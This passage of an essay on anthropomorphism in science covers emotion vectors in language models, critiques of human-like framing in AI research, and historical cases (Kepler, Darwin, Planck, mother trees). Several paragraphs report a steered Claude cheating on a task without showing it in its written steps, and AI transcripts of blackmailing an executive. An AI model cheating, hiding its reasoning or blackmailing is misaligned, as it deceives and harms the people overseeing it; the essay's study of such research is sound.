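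They also argue that the vectors are too consistent, because brain activity during an emotion varies between people and between occasions. This objection is less convincing because each vector is an average over about 1,200 stories, and an average gives a single pattern however much the individual cases vary. For the same reason, finding a vector for desperation does not show that every instance of desperation looks alike inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues anticipate the objection about duration, arguing that a language model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to, so it may not need a lasting state to behave consistently.

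*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work on two smaller models whose weights are public, and found similar vectors. The main difference among the vectors correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, at 0.81 in Claude and at 0.76 and 0.83 in the smaller models. The match with emotional intensity was weaker and depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

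This makes it unlikely that the vectors are peculiar to Claude, but it doesn't show what they are. Sofroniew and colleagues had called the arrangement unsurprising, because a much simpler program might derive it from the emotion words alone. Steering is better evidence, but van der Ben and colleagues did not try it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some of the changes were not very human, such as when one model began to produce Chinese characters and another emoji.

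### What human wording may hide

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often computer scientists write about their systems as if they were people. Their method hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a language model guess which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

log (probability of "he" or "she" ÷ probability of "it")

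A score above zero means a human pronoun fits better. "The model struggled to make up its mind" would probably score higher than "the model has 12 layers".

Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among nearly 159,000 computer science abstracts that mentioned a system, network or model, the anthropomorphic share rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. For papers on language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. These figures measure how abstracts are worded and don't show whether the wording led to errors. Some of the rise could also come from researchers changing topics, since papers on ethics and dialogue use more of this language than papers on grammar.

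Their main concern is with five assumptions that can remain even after someone has cleaned up the wording:

| Stage of work | Human-like assumption | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that suit people suit language models | Process text as raw bytes instead of pieces of words |
| Making models safe | A model must reason about human values | Specify limits on its output, as engineers do for control systems |
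| Testing | Human exams measure a model's abilities | Design tests around the ways in which text predictors fail |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like output deserves human judgements about intention | Treat the output as a simulation |
| Everyday use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured forms and guided steps |

Testing language models as if they were people can hide their weaknesses. A person who passes a hard exam can usually do easier versions of the same task, but a language model can do worse when a task or its answer was rare in its training data. Exams written for people aren't designed to check for this. McCoy and colleagues found the weakness by asking what would be difficult for a next-word predictor, and they would probably have missed it if they had asked what would be difficult for a student.

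Ibrahim and Cheng still see a place for human comparisons, which they credit with helping to produce several successful methods. They recommend describing a language model as playing a role, an idea that Marks and colleagues name as a forerunner of their own. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest, and differ mainly over whether human psychology should be the first place to look for a hypothesis.

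One successful method is to have a model write intermediate steps before its answer, which developers often call thinking. In 2025 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argued that researchers should stop reading this text as a record of thought. Members of the group had trained small models to find routes through mazes, using the steps of a standard search program as the intermediate text. The models often reached a correct route after writing invalid steps. Models that the group then trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze.

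If the steps had worked like a person's reasoning, replacing them with someone else's should have ruined the answers. The experiment shows that intermediate text can help without meaning what it appears to mean. But these models had learned only mazes, so they had no human characters to imitate. A large model trained on human explanations may use its steps differently. Claude's transcripts still give reason for caution. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards desperation in the adding task, it cheated more, but the text it wrote along the way showed no visible sign of desperation.

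In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a related criticism of research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers do not want. They compared this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked a clear theory of what would count as language. Herbert Terrace, whose work with a chimpanzee called Nim had raised hopes, later studied the videotapes and found that many of Nim's signs copied ones his teachers had just made.

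A transcript in which an AI threatens an executive can be as striking as a chimpanzee's apparent sentence, and an invented scenario with one obvious dramatic ending may prompt the threat just as Nim's teachers prompted his signs. This criticism applies less to the steering experiments, which compared rates of blackmail under different conditions and did not rely on one memorable transcript. It still applies to the inference from "this vector raises the rate" to "the Assistant was desperate", which Peiris wants to test.

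Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call seeing a mind in fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. They add that this does not make every psychological description of an AI system wrong, and they advise judging each ability separately. By that standard, evidence that a system can pursue a goal over many steps would justify saying so, but not that the system understands the goal, cares about it or is responsible for what happens.

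## Replacing human terms as a theory develops

A scientist who tests a human-like picture one feature at a time will often keep some features and drop others. The original word for the picture may then imply features that the scientist has dropped, and the scientist has to decide whether to replace it. Johannes Kepler faced this decision about the "soul" that he thought moved the planets. There is good evidence of how he made it, because when he reissued his first book in 1621, 25 years after it appeared, he kept the old text and added notes on where he had changed his mind.

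### A soul in the sun

*Analogical Reasoning and Conceptual Change* (Gentner, Brem et al., 1997) describes medieval scholars' belief that crystalline spheres, each with a spirit in charge, carried the planets round the earth. Theologians matched these spirits to the ranks of angels. Copernicus put the centre of the system near the sun in 1543, but astronomers still looked mainly for mathematical regularity in the heavens rather than a physical force that kept the planets moving.

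In 1596 Kepler noticed that the outer planets take longer to go round the sun than their longer paths can explain. Saturn, for example, is about 9.5 times as far from the sun as the earth is. At the earth's speed it would go round in 9.5 years, but it takes more than 29. Kepler saw two possible explanations. Either each planet had its own moving soul, and the souls were weaker further out, or a single soul in the sun moved all the planets and had less effect on the distant ones. He chose the second, which also implied, correctly, that any one planet slows down when its path takes it further from the sun.

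Kepler used a comparison with light to work out how the effect should weaken with distance. As light spreads out from a lamp, the same amount covers a larger and larger circle, so each part of the circle gets less. He supposed that the sun's push weakens in the same proportion, so a planet on a circle twice as large would get half the push. The idea of a soul had led him to propose a single mover, but his rule for calculating its effect did not depend on anything a soul might want.

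In his *Astronomia nova* of 1609, Kepler examined the comparison more strictly. By then he was calling the sun's influence a moving force or power. The table shows the main points he considered.

| Feature | Light | The sun's moving power | Kepler's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches distant bodies without showing itself on the way | Yes | Yes | Such an influence is possible |
| Spreads out without any loss | Yes | Yes | Both differ from a smell, which uses up its source |
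| Stops at an opaque body | Yes | No, or planets would halt during an eclipse | They are two different things |
| Takes effect at once | Yes, when it lights a surface | No | Matter responds slowly, as when light bleaches colours |
| Strength at twice the distance | A quarter | A half | The power spreads only in a plane |

Kepler had the most trouble with the bottom row. He knew that light spreads over a sphere, so it is a quarter as strong at twice the distance, but his theory required a power that only halved. He therefore wrote a long mathematical argument that the power spreads only at right angles to the sun's axis. He needed the power to halve because he believed, like Aristotle, that a planet would stop if nothing pushed it along, and that its speed was proportional to the push. In Newton's theory, a planet keeps moving without a push, while the sun pulls it inwards with a force that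 does fall to a quarter at twice the distance. The comparison with light would have given Kepler the right rule for gravity only if he had also thought of the force as an inward pull rather than a push along the orbit.

In 1621 Kepler wrote beside the old passage that "if for the word 'soul' you substitute the word 'force'", you have the principle of his celestial physics. He explained that he had once believed in a soul because of the physician Julius Caesar Scaliger's teaching about intelligences that move the heavens. He later reflected that the moving cause weakens with distance, as sunlight does, and concluded that it was something a body gives off. His reasoning makes sense, because a soul that decides to move a planet has no obvious reason to push half as hard at twice the distance.

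Kepler also came to attribute less of a mind to the planets. He asked how little a planet would need to know to move as it does, and considered whether it might only have to perceive how large the sun looks. Gentner and colleagues describe this as gradually stripping the idea of a mind of its properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*, he also took the orbits' elliptical shape as a sign that a natural power was at work rather than a mind, presumably because a mind would have chosen the circle as the more perfect curve.

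### How much of the soul was left

Gentner and colleagues think that at least some of Kepler's comparisons guided his thinking and were not just added afterwards to persuade readers. Their reasons are that he pursued the comparisons for decades, recorded where they failed, and was unusually open about ideas that led nowhere. But Kepler could have been honest and still remembered a change in his thinking as cleaner than it was.

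*Kepler's Theory of Force and His Medical Sources* (Regier, 2014) argues that the sun's soul remained the source of the force throughout Kepler's career, although the 1621 note suggests that force had simply replaced soul. In his 1604 work on optics, Kepler maintained that all light and heat come originally from some soul. He thought dead wood burns because it was once alive, and coal and sulphur burn because the earth's soul produced them. In 1619 he suggested that if the world has a soul, it lives in the sun and acts through rays of light.

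Regier also doubts that Scaliger much influenced the original theory. Scaliger's heavenly spheres turn because they understand and love God, whereas the planets in Kepler's 1596 theory move mainly because the sun drags them round. Regier finds a closer model in medicine. Physicians of the time believed that the soul acts on the body through "spirits", fine vapours that the heart makes from blood and that carry heat and movement to the limbs. Kepler compared the sun to the heart throughout his career, and compared its rays to these spirits.

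According to Regier, the idea of medical spirits helped Kepler. Spirits were thought to lie between soul and matter, so they gave him a model for an influence that has no matter of its own but still delivers a definite amount of power. He made the strength of the sun's force depend on the amount and density of the sun's matter, as well as on the soul.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a smaller role for the soul, keeping the sun turning, but the soul is still essential because the whole system depends on this rotation. Kepler seems to have removed the soul from his calculations, which were all that mattered for predicting the position of Mars, but kept it in his account of where the force came from.

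### What counts as a good comparison

In *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) see Kepler as part of a wider change in how scholars used comparisons, which they date to roughly 1570 to 1640. Before then, alchemists had paired planets with metals and colours. They matched the sun with gold and yellow because all three look alike. Jupiter's colour was blue because the god Jupiter ruled the sky. Saturn was matched with lead because the planet is slow and the metal is heavy, and with black because Saturn was the lord of death, death resembles night, and night is dark. The kind of link differed for almost every planet, and alchemists thought each additional link made a match stronger.

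Modern scientists mostly follow stricter rules, often without stating them. Gentner and Jeziorski list six:

- Each part of one system should match only one part of the other.
- Relations between the parts matter more than what the parts look like.
- Relations that form a connected system count for more than isolated ones.
- Other associations between the two systems add nothing.
- One should not blend several sources into a single comparison.
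- A likeness between two things is no evidence that one causes the other.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot followed these rules in 1824 when he compared a heat engine with a waterfall. The power of a waterfall depends on how much water falls and how far, and the power of an engine depends on how much heat passes through it and on the difference in temperature. The power of a waterfall is exactly proportional to its height, but Carnot wrote that nobody knew whether the same was true of heat and temperature. He asked whether a drop from 100 to 50 degrees gives as much power as a drop from 50 to 0. The first drop gives less. By the modern formula, an ideal engine turns about 13 per cent of the heat it takes in into work over the first drop and about 15 per cent over the second. Carnot wrongly thought of heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy, but he left this question open instead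 of answering it from that idea.

Kepler stated the principle in a letter of 1608. He wrote that he too played with symbols, but "I do not forget that I am playing". He argued that symbols prove nothing unless one can show how two things are connected and what causes the connection. In his work on optics, he used an analogy to relate the circle, the ellipse and other curves, then wrote, "Analogy has shown, and Geometry confirms."

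Gentner and Jeziorski base their history on a few writers, and the alchemists were vague partly to keep their recipes secret. But secrecy does not explain everything, because outsiders can guess a match based on colour more easily than one based on a theory. The change was not entirely new, since Plato and Aristotle had used analogy in something like the modern way. It was also incomplete. As late as 1727, the chemist Herman Boerhaave was still working out what copper is made of from the shape of its alchemical symbol.

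### Darwin and the imaginary chooser

Kepler replaced the word "soul" but kept the idea of a soul in his theory. Charles Darwin never believed that anyone was choosing which animals survive, but he kept the term "natural selection," which suggests that someone is. He based the term on the work of breeders, who select the animals they want to breed from.

The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection* shows that complaints about the term "natural selection" began before *On the Origin of Species* came out in 1859. The American botanist Asa Gray objected in 1857 that Darwin was treating selection as an agent. Darwin answered that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation", and that without it he would have to keep writing out a longer phrase about how slight, useful, inherited variations are preserved. In 1860 he told the geologist Charles Lyell that it was probably a bad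 term, but changing it would make the confusion worse.

Darwin defended the term "natural selection" in the third edition of *On the Origin of Species*. One critic had argued that it could not apply to plants because plants have no will. Darwin admitted that the term was a misnomer if taken literally. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements without supposing that an acid elects the base it combines with, and that nobody objected to saying that gravity rules the planets.

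Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently, thought these explanations were not working. In a letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866, he gave two recent examples. An article in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* had accused Darwin of failing to see that selection needs an intelligent "chooser" to watch over it, and the French philosopher Paul Janet had made much the same objection. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with breeders, and Darwin's habit of writing about nature as a person who selects and prefers, which he admitted he tended to do himself. He proposed replacing the term, wherever possible, with "survival of the fittest", which the philosopher Herbert Spencer had introduced two years earlier.

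Wallace also thought that "natural selection" described the process badly, because nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate the most unfavourable ones". Suppose a breeder keeps the best two puppies in a litter of ten, while a hard winter kills the worst two in another. Both raise the average, but the winter leaves eight dogs, most of them ordinary. Someone who pictures nature as a breeder may expect much stricter selection than occurs.

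In his reply of 5 July 1866, Darwin agreed with much of this. He called Spencer's phrase excellent and said he would have used it often in the new edition if the letter had come two months sooner. But he pointed out that it cannot serve as the subject of a verb, as "natural selection" does in "natural selection preserves", and he still saw some advantage in a term that connected nature with breeding. The old term was also in wide use by then, and he expected it to become clearer in time, so that "the objections to its use will grow weaker & weaker". He also doubted that any term would have made the idea clear to everybody, since people still misunderstood Malthus on population.

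In the fifth edition of *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin added "survival of the fittest" to the title of the chapter on natural selection, to seven places in its text and to six places elsewhere in the book. He also addressed Wallace's criticism, which he had called unanswerable, that he used "natural selection" both for the survival of some variations over others and for the changes that result. The fifth edition discusses what is favourable to "the production of new species through natural selection", where the first discussed what is favourable to natural selection.

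The new phrase caused its own misunderstandings. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* recounts that many readers took "fittest" to mean the strongest or healthiest, when it means those best suited to their circumstances. In 1871 the philosopher James Martineau read the phrase as "survival of the better", and Spencer had to explain that it did not mean that. Darwin was therefore probably right that no short term would have been safe from misreading. His prediction also came true among biologists, who now use "natural selection" without imagining a chooser. Wallace was more concerned about general readers, who take "selection" in its everyday sense.

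### Taking the senses out of physics

In a lecture to students at Leiden on 9 December 1908, the physicist Max Planck argued for freeing physics from human senses as well as human minds (*Vorträge und Erinnerungen*, Planck, 1949). Physicists had originally divided their subject by the senses, with acoustics for hearing, optics for sight, and the theory of heat for warmth. By 1908 acoustics had become part of mechanics, and optics had joined magnetism in the theory of electricity. Physicists had also stopped defining tones, colours and temperatures by how people perceive them.

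Replacing human terms helps scientists recognize what things have in common even when people perceive them differently. A steel spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same drawer because it draws heat out of the hand faster, but the two are at the same temperature. A science of felt warmth would have to treat them differently. Similarly, people can see visible light but not radio waves, although the two differ only in wavelength.

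Planck accepted that the new picture of the world had disadvantages, but he thought its unity outweighed them. This unity included "unity for all scientists, nations, and cultures", as translated in *The Mach-Planck Polemics* (Planck, 1992).

The lecture was partly an attack on Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher who expected physics to develop in almost the opposite direction. In the preface to the first edition of *The Analysis of Sensations*, Mach wrote that physicists should expect the next great clarification of their field's foundations to come from biology, particularly from the study of sensations. For Mach, a physical object was a fairly stable group of sensations, and physics described how sensations depend on one another. Planck objected that Copernicus, Kepler and Newton had believed they were describing a real world, not just arranging their experiences economically.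 He later granted that logic alone could not refute Mach's view, but he still thought the view was unreasonable.

Frank (1917), in *Die Bedeutung der physikalischen Erkenntnistheorie Machs für das Geistesleben der Gegenwart*, observed that philosophers often treated Mach as an amateur and physicists often regretted that he had strayed from solid realism, yet both groups kept discussing him. One reason may be that Mach and Planck were each right about something different. A physicist can define temperature without mentioning warmth, as Planck wanted, but still has to read the thermometer by eye. Mach's approach can also help remove a human assumption. Einstein said that reading Mach and David Hume had helped him question the idea that everyone shares the same "now". He did this by asking how an observer could establish that two distant events were simultaneous.

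Planck's approach worked better than Mach's for atoms. Mach doubted that atoms were real because nobody could sense them. His position became hard to defend once Jean Perrin's measurements of jiggling specks in water, begun in 1908, agreed with the predictions of atomic theory. Asking what people can observe helps to find hidden assumptions, but the limits of human senses are not enough reason to reject something.

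### The intuition may outlast the word

People can still think in human terms after those terms have been removed from a theory they use. In 2013 the psychologists Deborah Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston reported a study in which physical scientists at leading American universities judged explanations as true or false. Some of the explanations wrongly gave a natural thing a purpose, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Some of the scientists had unlimited time, while others had about three seconds for each sentence.

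The scientists who had to hurry accepted more of the mistaken purpose-based explanations, as did hurried undergraduates and other adults. They still did well on control sentences, so hurrying had not just made them careless. The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations overall than the other groups. In a second study, however, they did no better than scholars in the humanities, which suggests that long education reduces the tendency to accept such explanations but that training in science adds little.

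Kelemen and her colleagues concluded that people explain things by purposes by default, and that scientists learn to override the habit without losing it. This fits Scherr and colleagues' finding that some graduate students could recite that simultaneity is relative and still believed in a single "now". But a quick "true" is hard to interpret, because someone with three seconds to read the sentence about trees might take "so that" to mean "with the result that", which would make the sentence roughly correct.

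Anat Zohar and Shlomit Ginossar raised a similar doubt in 1998 about school biology, where many teachers regarded human-like and purpose-based explanations as taboo. They found that pupils who accept such wording do not necessarily reason that way. For example, a pupil may agree that a plant bends because it "wants" light while knowing that plants don't want anything.

A teacher could ask for a prediction to find out whether a pupil who says a plant "wants" light believes a false explanation or is using shorthand. Suppose a lamp gives enough light to make a seedling bend but far too little to feed it. A pupil who thinks the benefit causes the bending should expect the seedling not to bend. One who uses "wants" as shorthand for a response that evolved because it usually helps the plant should expect it to bend anyway. The same question would show whether a hurried scientist had accepted the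 false explanation or only the loose wording.

### Trees that look after their young

Shorthand that is harmless when one careful person uses it can still affect what a whole field notices. Many fungi live on tree roots and exchange nutrients for sugar, and a single fungus can connect several trees. In 1997 the forest ecologist Suzanne Simard and her colleagues reported in *Nature* that carbon had passed between birch and Douglas fir seedlings in a Canadian forest. The firs had a net gain of carbon, which was larger when they were in shade. Popular books and films later described "mother trees" that feed their offspring and warn their neighbours of danger through an underground network.

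Carbon may reach the shaded fir because it tends to move from where there is plenty to where there is little, whatever lies at either end. This would explain the transfer without treating the fir as a neighbour in need. Some of the carbon might also travel through the soil without passing through the fungus.

In 2023 Justine Karst, Melanie Jones and Jason Hoeksema examined the evidence for three popular claims about these networks. All three researchers had studied the networks themselves, and Jones had co-authored the 1997 paper. They concluded that biologists had mapped the networks in too few forests to call them widespread. They also reviewed 26 field studies to check the claim that the networks help seedlings, and found that being connected most often made no clear difference and helped about as often as it did harm. They found no published field evidence for the third claim, that mature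 trees favour their own offspring.

They then checked how later papers had cited the field research. The share of unsupported claims had doubled in 25 years, and authors tended to cite the positive effects and leave out other explanations. A reader who relied only on these citations would have thought the case was getting stronger.

The picture of a caring parent may have contributed to this citation bias. It leads researchers to look for seedlings that benefit, and makes them less likely to consider that a connection might harm a seedling or that the fungus might direct the carbon to its own advantage. Researchers across the field would then share the same blind spot. But the citation figures do not show what caused the bias, since scientists in many fields cite positive results more often than negative ones.

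Simard, Teresa Ryan and David Perry published a reply in 2025 defending the research on these networks. Other biologists point to plants such as the ghost pipe, which has no chlorophyll and lives on carbon that fungi have taken from trees. The ghost pipe is good evidence that carbon can pass from a tree through a fungus into another plant, but it gives little support to the idea of a caring parent, because it is a parasite.

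### A working checklist

To use a human-like picture without being misled by it, a scientist can work through five steps, shown here for the claim that mother trees feed their young.

1. **List the known matches, the known mismatches and the untested features**, as Hesse recommended. Adult trees do produce seedlings, and fungi can connect the two. Trees have no brains and do not suckle. Whether they give more to their own offspring is untested or in dispute.
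2. **Restate the claim without mental terms.** For example, "Seedlings that share a fungus with their parent tree receive more carbon from it, and survive more often, than unrelated seedlings that share the same fungus." If nothing testable is left after this step, the picture has not yet produced a hypothesis.
3. **Name a rival.** The carbon may leak from the roots and reach the seedling through the soil, or it may go into the fungus and stay there.
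4. **Check the regime.** Divide the carbon that a seedling receives by the carbon it makes for itself. If the answer is one part in a thousand, "feeding" is the wrong word even if the transfer is real. A replacement theory should also give the old answer wherever the old picture worked.
5. **Fix in advance the result that would retire the picture.** A fine mesh can keep roots apart while letting fungi through, and a finer one can keep out both. If seedlings do equally well behind either mesh in several forests, the network is not feeding them to any useful extent. If they do better with the fungus, but a tree's own offspring gain no more than strangers, researchers can keep the network and drop the mother.
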